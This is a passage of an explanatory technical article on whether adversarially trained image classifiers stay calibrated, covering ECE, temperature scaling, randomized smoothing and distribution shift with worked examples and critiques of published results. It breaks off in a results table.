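# Calibration and adversarial robustness in neural classifiers: when they conflict under attack and distribution shift

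## What do calibration, adversarial robustness and a certified radius mean?

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list, together with a score between 0 and 1 called its confidence. People who rely on such a classifier usually want it to be calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. They also want it to be adversarially robust, which means that small changes to the input don't change its answer, even when an opponent chooses them carefully.

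Calibration and robustness both matter wherever someone acts on a classifier's output. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a hospital that passes a case to a doctor when the classifier's confidence is low, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure whether the road is clear. An attacker who can alter the input could change the classifier's answer, and possibly also the confidence that determines whether a human reviews it. So it matters whether the standard methods for making a classifier robust leave its confidence reliable enough to act on.

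### Confidence and how to check it

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive scores that add up to 1, giving class k the score e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)). Confidence is the largest of these scores. It looks like a probability, but the softmax function does not ensure that it matches the share of predictions that are correct. Under the definition that Guo and colleagues use, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the predictions with confidence p is correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

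On a finite test set, few predictions share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare, bin by bin, the mean confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the fraction of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their mean confidence. Suppose the bins are 0.2 wide and a classifier makes ten predictions, four with confidence 0.95, four with 0.75 and two with 0.55.

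| Bin | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.27. The classifier is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest, and the absolute value keeps those errors from cancelling. With bins 0.5 wide, though, the same ten predictions all fall in one bin, with accuracy 0.70 and mean confidence 0.79, and the ECE drops to 0.09. Using only ten predictions exaggerates the effect of bin width, but more data does not remove it, so two ECE figures are comparable only if they were computed with the same binning method. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, call the binned estimate notoriously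 unreliable for this reason, and point out that nobody can estimate the true calibration error without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence.

The top-label Brier score is computed without bins, as the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the three right answers at 0.95 contribute 0.05² each, and the wrong one contributes 0.95². At 0.75, each right answer contributes 0.25² and each wrong one 0.75². The two right answers at 0.55 contribute 0.45² each. The sum is 2.565, more than a third of which comes from the single mistake at 0.95, and the score is about 0.257.

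A Brier score combines calibration and refinement. The calibration part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of predictions. The refinement part is low when the classifier sorts its predictions into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For the ten predictions, the calibration part is about 0.082 and the refinement part is about 0.175.

A more accurate classifier is not always better calibrated. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) constructs small two-class datasets that show this. The first three rows below are cases from that paper, and the last adds a classifier that does no better than chance.

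| Confidence on every input | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The coin toss in the bottom row is useless but has a perfect ECE, while the classifier in the top row has a terrible ECE even though it never errs. Both have a Brier score of 0.25, which comes entirely from miscalibration in the top row and entirely from lack of refinement in the bottom row.

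### Temperature scaling

The usual fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax. For logits 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. A T below 1 raises confidence towards 1, while a T above 1 lowers it, and in the limit of large T every class gets the same score. The best T is the one that minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(score of the true class), on labelled examples that the network did not train on. Finding it takes a fraction of a second because T is the only unknown.

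Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

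The method has three limits. A single T moves all confidences in the same direction, so it cannot fix the ten predictions above, where the high confidences need lowering and the low ones raising. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the examples used for fitting, the best T is zero and every confidence becomes 1, as Mattei and Loureiro warn. Fitting T also relies on future inputs resembling the fitting examples.

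### Attacks, and changes that nobody chose

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x that an opponent picks so that the classifier errs on x + δ. Two common measures of its size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the opponent move every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 limit lets the opponent make large changes to a few values or small changes to many. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) give the example of an ℓ2 limit of 1.0, which allows changing one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about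 1.74, so robustness up to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 does not cover an opponent with that ℓ∞ limit.

Adversarial training puts such perturbations into the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss L that any allowed perturbation δ can cause on an input x with label y. The outer minimum is over the network's parameters θ, which training adjusts to make that loss small. To approximate the inner maximum, they use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside the allowed set S if it has left it. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart to CIFAR-100, their network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks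 they tried. This result is evidence of robustness but not a guarantee, because a better search might find harmful perturbations that PGD missed. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many such empirical defences.

In a distribution shift, the data change without an attacker choosing the change, as when a clinic buys a new scanner or fog settles on the road. These changes can be far larger than any ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit in use, but they aren't designed to exploit a particular network's weaknesses. Mathematically, a shift changes the distribution of inputs being averaged over, while an attack replaces the average with a maximum taken separately at each input. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data moved away from the training set.

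### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing proves robustness instead of searching for attacks. It turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier, which assigns x the class that the base classifier most often gives to noisy copies of x. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Choose a noise level σ and train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of that standard deviation. A network that has only seen clean images tends to fail on noisy ones.
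2. Make 100 noisy copies of the input, classify each, and take the most common class as the candidate, A.
3. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them the base classifier assigns to A. Each copy is one vote.
4. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit on p_A, the true vote share of A over all possible noise. With α = 0.001, the limit exceeds the true share at most once in a thousand runs. ("Confidence" has its statistical sense here and has nothing to do with the classifier's score.)
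5. If the limit is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise return A with a certified radius.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_B is the vote share of the runner-up class and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96, because 97.5% of a bell curve lies below 1.96 standard deviations. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R changes the smoothed classifier's answer. In practice one puts the lower limit in for p_A and, to be safe, assumes that every other vote went to a single rival, so that p_B = 1 − p_A. The formula then shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

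Votes under random noise can bound the effect of a deliberate attack because moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers with vote share p_A at x, the one that loses the most votes for A in the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its vote share for A after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least as large a share, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's internals. It is also the best guarantee available from the vote shares alone.

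Here is the calculation for several vote counts out of 100,000, at two noise levels.

| Votes for A | Lower limit on p_A | Φ⁻¹ of the limit | R at σ = 0.25 | R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,100 | 0.496 | – | abstain | abstain |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 0.95 | 1.91 |

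Doubling σ doubles the radius if the vote share stays the same, but the share often falls because more noise hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The table also shows that different vote shares can give the same radius when σ differs. A limit of 0.897 at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of 0.32, as does a limit of 0.74 at σ = 0.5.

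The last row gives a ceiling on the radius. Even if all n copies vote for A, the sample may have missed a few dissenting votes, so the lower limit on A's vote share is α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure. More samples raise the ceiling very slowly. By the same formula, 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes and 5σ about 24 million. Near the ceiling, tiny differences in vote share change the radius a lot. Sun and colleagues note that at σ = 1, raising the share from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0.

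### Two scores that both pass for confidence

A smoothed classifier's confidence in a class can be defined as the vote share, which is the fraction of noisy copies of the input assigned to that class, or as the averaged confidence, which is the class's mean softmax score over those copies. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) argues for averaging because a vote count treats a copy classified at 51% the same as one classified at 99%.

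The vote share and the averaged confidence can differ widely. If the classifier gives class A a score of 0.6 on 90 of 100 noisy copies and 0.3 on the other 10, the vote share is 0.90 and the averaged confidence is 0.57. The two measures can even favour different classes. In a two-class problem, if A scores 0.51 on 60 copies and 0.01 on the other 40, A wins the vote with 60%, but its average score is 0.31, so B has the higher average. Temperature scaling of the base classifier changes the averaged confidence but not the votes. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) use the averaged score for training because a count of votes gives no usable gradient, and they show that the averaged score approaches the vote share as the temperature goes to zero.

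Neither score is a probability of being right. A vote share measures how consistently the base classifier gives the same answer under noise, and that answer can be wrong. A classifier that answers "cat" to every input always has a vote share of 1 and the largest radius the method can certify. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right only 10% of the time, so its ECE is 0.9 if the vote share is read as confidence.

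Measures of certified robustness also take correctness into account. Certified accuracy at radius r is the fraction of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at r = 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best σ for each radius. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, with wrong answers counted as zero. It equals the area under the plot of certified accuracy against r. Sun and colleagues want researchers to abandon ACR because gains on easy inputs raise it far more than gains on hard ones.

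The mean certified radius depends heavily on how wrong answers are treated. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) raised σ from 0.12 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10. The mean radius of the correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. The mean over all images rose from 0.28 to about 0.5, then fell to 0.32 because so many images were now misclassified.

### Three meanings of "calibration of a robust model"

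A claim that a robust model is well calibrated may refer to any of three measurements. Clean calibration, which most published figures report, is the ECE or Brier score on unperturbed inputs from the training distribution. Calibration under shift is the same measurement on data from a changed distribution, with the model and any fitted temperature kept fixed. Worst-case calibration is the largest calibration error an attacker can cause with perturbations up to a given size. Emde and colleagues define it for the ECE as a maximum over perturbations of all test inputs at once, because calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single input.

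A certified radius does not settle that worst case, because it guarantees that the predicted class stays the same but not the score. For example, the input in the table with a lower limit of 0.897 at σ = 0.25 has a certified radius of 0.32. A perturbation of length 0.25 is within that radius, so it cannot change the predicted class, but it lowers the guaranteed vote share from 0.90 to 0.60, by the formula above.

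## Are adversarially trained models well calibrated on ordinary inputs?

The adversarial training objective does not constrain a network's confidence on unperturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10, most adversarially trained networks are underconfident, often by a wide margin. However, one large study reports that adversarial training greatly improves calibration, and results on ImageNet depend on which models are evaluated.

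### Underconfidence on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers and reports how well the networks collected by 2021 were calibrated on clean inputs. With 15 equal-width bins, the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a mean ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for a standard network.

The ECE measures the size of the calibration error but not its direction, so Croce and colleagues used the temperature that best corrects each network to determine whether it was overconfident or underconfident. For most robust networks this temperature was below 1, which means that their confidence was too low. The only overconfident networks were the standard one and one trained with a method that maximises the margin (the distance from an input to the nearest change of class) instead of using a fixed perturbation size.

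The worst robust network had an ECE of 70% although it classified 85% of the test images correctly. Its mean confidence must therefore have been around 0.15, when the lowest possible value with ten classes is 0.1. The likely cause is a missing scale factor, which is harmless. The network normalises both the features and the weights that enter its last layer, so each logit is a cosine between −1 and 1 unless the code scales it up. With ten unscaled logits, confidence cannot exceed 0.45. This outlier does not explain the 21% average, which only falls to about 20% without it if the average covers all 39 ℓ∞ networks in the collection.

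Temperature scaling considerably narrowed the calibration gap between robust and standard networks but did not close it. Croce and colleagues searched a fine grid for the temperature that minimised the ECE itself, instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, so no single temperature could have corrected the remaining miscalibration in robust networks.

Most networks trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 were also underconfident, and most were worse calibrated than the standard network both before and after scaling. The two exceptions were a network with an ECE of 1.41% before scaling, against 3.71% for the standard network, and another with 1.00% after scaling, against 1.11%. The second difference is so small that another choice of bins might reverse it.

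### A study with the opposite result

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, took 71 robust networks from the same leaderboard and trained each architecture again without adversarial training or extra data. On clean CIFAR-10 images, they report a mean ECE of 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. RobustBench has a similar figure for robust networks, 0.21, but a much lower one for ordinary networks, 0.04.

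An ECE of 0.67 is not possible for an accurate and confident classifier. Let a be the accuracy, o the mean confidence on wrong answers, and u the mean distance between confidence and 1 on right answers. Then, whatever the bins,

ECE ≤ a·u + (1 − a)·o

because the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in a bin is never larger than the average distance between correctness and confidence in that bin. At 95% accuracy, the second term is at most 0.05. An ECE of 0.67 would then need u to be at least 0.65, meaning that the network's confidence averages no more than 0.35 when it is right. Grabinski and colleagues describe the reverse: apart from two unusual architectures, their ordinary networks were highly confident in right and wrong answers alike.

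Their formula could explain the value of 0.67. It defines a family of errors, ECE_p = (E[|confidence − accuracy at that confidence|^p])^(1/p), where p = 1 gives the ordinary ECE and a larger p gives more weight to the largest gaps. Even p = 2 would give too small a value, since ECE_2 cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is about 0.22 for a network that is 95% accurate and always almost certain. Only a much larger p could give 0.67, because ECE_p approaches the single largest gap as p grows.

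The 0.67 might also be the mean confidence on wrong answers, mislabeled as ECE. An earlier workshop version of the paper by Grabinski and colleagues has a chart of overconfidence on CIFAR-10 with the same axis ranges as the later ECE chart, and the later text still describes the ECE chart as showing a fall in overconfidence. The results under attack also support this reading. PGD cut the accuracy of the ordinary networks to between 4% and 18%, yet their reported ECE rose only from 0.67 to 0.68. An ordinary ECE would have changed enormously, while the mean confidence on wrong answers could well have stayed the same. But the 0.19 for robust networks doesn't fit this reading, because it would put their average confidence when wrong close to 0.1, the minimum possible with ten classes. The 0.67 remains unexplained, and it is not evidence that standard training ruins the ECE.

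The pairs also differ in more than adversarial training. One very large architecture reached 91.1% clean accuracy with adversarial training and extra data, but 87.9% with ordinary training and no extra data. On CIFAR-100, where the same calculation gave plausible values, the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.30 for robust networks and 0.31 for ordinary ones. Grabinski and colleagues write that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data, and claim only that these models are consistently less overconfident.

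### Less confident mistakes, larger calibration error

That narrower claim is compatible with RobustBench, because Grabinski and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean o, the mean confidence on wrong answers. A network can have a much lower o than another but a much higher ECE. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern the two studies describe.

| | Standard network | Robust network |
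|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mean confidence overall | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Lowest possible ECE | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Highest possible ECE | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The lowest possible ECE is the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, and the inequality above gives the highest. The robust network has the advantage of assigning far lower confidence to its mistakes. But it makes three times as many, and it also assigns low confidence to the 85% of answers it gets right, which carry most of the weight in the average.

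A network that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, even if its confidence is always 1, but it can be underconfident by much more. On an easy dataset like CIFAR-10, a method that lowers confidence on all inputs can therefore reduce ECE only slightly but can increase it a lot.

A low o is not a requirement of calibration anyway. If a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated and has an o of 0.9. What a low o together with a low u does measure is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters to the hospital that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor. A common score for this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, known as the AUC. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Grabinski and colleagues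 report these values for two architectures:

| Architecture | Standard training | Two adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 0.896 | 0.890 and 0.852 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.933 | 0.897 and 0.885 |

Standard training does better in both rows, but averaged over all the networks in the study, the two groups performed about equally well on clean data. The adversarially trained networks' lower confidence in their mistakes therefore does not make those mistakes easier to pick out, because most of it comes from lower confidence in all their predictions.

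### ImageNet, where the choice of models decides

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 networks on ImageNet and tried to reproduce the earlier finding. They first compared three standard networks from the ResNet family, an older type of convolutional network, with adversarially trained versions of the same three. The mean ECE was 0.27 for the standard networks and 0.09 for the adversarially trained ones, in line with what Grabinski and colleagues had reported for ImageNet.

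The 0.27 is somewhat suspect. Standard networks of these sizes classify about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so even a confidence of 1 on every photograph would give a mean ECE of only about 0.25. At least one of the three networks was therefore probably underconfident on many inputs. Elsewhere in the paper, Hesse and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.04 for five standard ResNets, two of which have the same names as networks in the group of three. Either the third network in that group is extraordinarily badly calibrated, or the two averages come from different trained weights. A name like "ResNet50" specifies only the architecture, and some training recipes soften the labels, which lowers confidence. The advantage of adversarial training could disappear in a comparison with better calibrated standard ResNets.

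A broader test compared 11 standard networks with 11 adversarially trained counterparts, including newer convolutional networks and transformers. This time, calibration error rose with adversarial training, from 0.0056 to 0.0068. Each value is the square root of the product of the ECE and the adaptive calibration error, which uses equally filled bins and averages over the scores of all 1,000 classes. Most of those scores are close to zero, so the combined number is tiny and should not be compared with the 4% and 21% from RobustBench.

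The evidence for the rise is weak. Its p-value was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a difference at least this large would occur by chance in 10 to 20% of comparisons even if adversarial training had no effect. Six of the 11 pairs also belong to a single family, ConvNeXt. Hesse and colleagues write of "a trend" in one place, which fits the data better than their statement elsewhere that adversarial training "impairs calibration".

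Training convolutional networks on a larger set of images affected calibration more than adversarial training did. It cut the same calibration error from 0.0048 to 0.0026, a statistically significant difference. Someone who wants a well calibrated ImageNet classifier therefore has more to gain from using more training data than from avoiding adversarial training.

Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their main robustness score, the share of accuracy that survives two simple attacks, can rise without adversarial training or much robustness to stronger attacks. One modern training recipe without adversarial training raised the score from 0.12 to 0.47 and lowered calibration error, but the same networks scored only 0.05 under the stronger RobustBench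 attacks. However, when Hesse and colleagues repeated the correlations with those stronger attacks, their statistically significant conclusions stayed the same.

The three studies' results may differ because the effect of adversarial training on ECE depends as much on the standard network's calibration as on the training itself. Adversarial training lowers confidence, which can help if the standard network was strongly overconfident. If its error was already small, as on CIFAR-10, the same change makes the network much too underconfident. The ImageNet figures can't confirm this explanation, because neither of the measures that Hesse and colleagues combine distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

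### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

A case simple enough to solve by hand shows where the underconfidence comes from. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the input is a single number x. In class +1, x follows a bell curve centred on μ with variance 1, and in class −1 the same curve centred on −μ. The log-odds of class +1, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other class, are

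−(x − μ)²/2 + (x + μ)²/2 = 2μx

so the true probability of class +1 at x is 1/(1 + e^(−2μx)).

We now train a linear model with log-odds wx + b. Its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−y(wx + b))), and the attacker may move x by up to ε.

1. With w positive, the loss rises as x moves away from its own class. The attacker's best move is always the full step towards the other class, from x to x − yε.
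2. The attack therefore shifts the whole bell curve of class +1 from μ to μ − ε, and that of class −1 from −μ to −(μ − ε). The variance stays at 1.
3. Minimising the worst-case loss is now the same as ordinary logistic regression on these shifted curves. By the formula above, with μ − ε in place of μ, the best log-odds are 2(μ − ε)x.

The model learns a slope of 2(μ − ε), but the correct slope for clean data is 2μ. With μ = 1, ε = 0.5 and x = 1, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, while the true probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. The boundary between the classes stays at x = 0, so accuracy does not change.

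| ε (with μ = 1) | Confidence at x = 1 | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | T that repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.841 | 0.799 | 0.042 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.841 | 0.735 | 0.106 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.841 | 0.636 | 0.205 | 0.25 |

Dividing the logits by T = (μ − ε)/μ restores the learned slope to 2μ and corrects the calibration exactly. The required T goes to zero as ε approaches μ. Once ε reaches μ, the attacker can make the two curves coincide, so the best slope is zero. The model then has a confidence of 0.5 on every input, and its logits contain no information that temperature scaling could recover.

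With several independent features and an ℓ∞ attacker, adversarial training also lowers accuracy. Each feature i has its own mean μᵢ, and by the same argument its weight is 2(μᵢ − ε), or zero if μᵢ is below ε. For two features with means 1 and 0.6, and ε = 0.5, the ideal weights are 2 and 1.2, but adversarial training gives 1 and 0.2. The model nearly ignores the weaker feature, and accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.86. A temperature of about 0.46 still makes the model perfectly calibrated, because its output is again one bell curve per class, but it does not restore the lost accuracy because the two weights stay in the wrong proportion.

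### From bell curves to real networks

The calculation assumes unlimited data, a linear model and normally distributed classes. In this setting, standard training produces perfect calibration, so adversarial training can only worsen it. Real networks trained without an attacker are overconfident. Guo and colleagues traced part of this overconfidence to networks that already classify nearly every training image correctly but keep raising their confidence to lower the training loss. Adversarial training counteracts this overconfidence, and a mild amount may cancel it.

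This could be why the exceptions in RobustBench appeared among the ℓ2 networks. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm more than three times the ℓ2 attacker's limit of 0.5, so training against the ℓ2 attacker should lower confidence less. The margin-maximising networks also fit this explanation, because they do not train at one fixed ε and were the only overconfident networks Croce and colleagues found apart from the standard one. Neither observation tests the explanation, which would require training the same network at several values of ε and checking whether the best temperature falls as ε increases.

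The bell curves also make temperature scaling look better than it is. In that example, the log-odds are all wrong by the same factor, so a single temperature can correct them. A deep network can shrink its log-odds by different amounts for different images, for instance more for images near a class boundary than for easy ones. A single temperature then leaves some error, as it did in RobustBench. This is one reason research on training methods continues, and Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) still describe robustness and reliable uncertainty as a trade-off that their method improves.

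In the simple case, no temperature calibrates the model on both clean and attacked inputs, because it gives the same confidence to any two inputs with the same x. Its log-odds before scaling, 2(μ − ε)x, are wrong for clean inputs but right for inputs that the attacker has moved by the full ε. With μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacked input that ends up at x = 1 belongs to class +1 with probability 0.73, which matches the model's confidence. Setting T to 0.5 corrects the confidence on clean inputs, raising it to 0.88 at x = 1, but that is too high for attacked inputs.

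## Does calibration survive a change in the data, and does robustness help?

Calibration usually gets worse when the data change, because accuracy falls further than confidence does. Adversarial training can limit the damage on artificially corrupted images, mainly by keeping accuracy up. There is very little evidence on natural changes such as a new hospital or camera.

### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

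A confidence score of 0.95 is calibrated if the classifier is right on 95% of the images that get that score, and a shift in the data changes which images those are.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives every image a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.65 and is perfectly calibrated in clear weather. In fog, it gives the high score less often, and both scores become less reliable.

| Confidence | Share of clear images | Accuracy, clear | Share of foggy images | Accuracy, fog | Confidence at T = 3.5 |
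|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Accuracy falls by 27 points, from 0.89 to 0.62, while mean confidence falls by only 6 points, from 0.89 to 0.83. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.21. Harder data alone would not have caused this miscalibration. If fog had only made the high score rarer, with accuracies still at 0.95 and 0.65, overall accuracy would have fallen to 0.83, matching mean confidence.

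Dividing the logits by 3.5 gives the last column. The classifier is now badly underconfident in clear weather, with an ECE of 0.22. In fog its ECE is only 0.02, so it looks well calibrated there although it has learned nothing about fog. A low ECE under shift therefore means little unless the same classifier, at the same temperature, is also well calibrated on clean data.

Real networks show the same loss of calibration. The usual test set is CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that temperature scaling cut a 121-layer network's ECE from 4.62% to 1.75% on clean images, but the scaled network's ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 17.16%.

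### Eight natural shifts

Results on artificial corruptions may not carry over to real shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally shifted test sets. The test sets included mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new locations. They compared five training losses, none of them adversarial, and ten ways of correcting confidence after training.

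For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task when fitting the correction helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, which helped even with medical scans. Plain temperature scaling fitted this way did at least as well as a method designed for shifts that computes a separate temperature for each image.

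The improvement often made calibration on clean data worse, and this trade-off was visible on five of the eight datasets. It is expected with temperature scaling, because the texture images can change only T, and a higher T lowers confidence on every image, shifted or not, as in the fog example. Lower confidence may suit someone who expects a shift, but the corrected model is no better at recognising one.

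Without any correction after training, calibration under shift was best with a loss that combined label smoothing, which softens the training labels, with a penalty on overly concentrated predictions. This loss gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight datasets, but again it often made calibration on clean data somewhat worse.

Starting from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large and varied collection of images, also improved calibration on both clean and shifted data, as did averaging the outputs of three models. The texture images often made these ensembles worse, and the best approach under shift was to fit an ordinary temperature to each member before averaging. A likely reason is that the members disagree more on unfamiliar images, so averaging already lowers confidence where it is too high.

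### Removing fine detail during training

Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by changing the training itself. They assume that shifts mostly alter fine texture, which networks use as a shortcut, and leave overall shapes intact. In each pass through the data, they blur away the fine detail in a random 5% of the training images. This alone makes the network underconfident on clean images, so they add a correction. Let g be the gradient of the main loss and c the gradient of a calibration loss on unfiltered images. If g · c is negative, a training step along g would worsen clean calibration, and they replace g with

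g − (g · c / ‖c‖²) c

which removes the harmful component. They tested both parts separately on a 50-layer network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 95.2% | 11.54% | 75.2% | 9.78% |
| Gradient correction only | 95.2% | 2.24% | 74.4% | 18.60% |
| Both | 95.0% | 0.65% | 75.2% | 6.78% |

The filter alone gives an underconfident network that looks well calibrated only on corrupted images. The full method does better. Its mean confidence can differ from its accuracy by no more than the ECE, so mean confidence was at least 94.3% on clean images and at most 82.0% on corrupted ones. Confidence therefore responded to the corruption, falling by at least 12 points while accuracy fell by about 20.

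The advantage is smaller on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the full method had an ECE of 2.36%, compared with 12.23% for standard training and 6.18% for standard training with temperature scaling. But the loss function it builds on had an ECE of 2.74% alone. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the full method had an ECE of 2.62% and the filter alone 2.57%.

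Tests on artificial corruptions can be misleading. In the same comparison, AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of altered images, cut the ECE on the artificially corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C from 23.51% to 11.03%. On the tissue slides, however, it raised the ECE from 12.23% to 16.99%, and accuracy fell from 87% to 71%.

### Adversarially trained networks on corrupted images

Few studies have measured the ECE of adversarially trained networks on shifted data. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) uses ECE on corrupted CIFAR images to compare ways of labelling altered training examples. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) compares adversarial training with standard training more directly. Its CIFAR-10 results are below, with the temperature in the last column fitted on clean images only.

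| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
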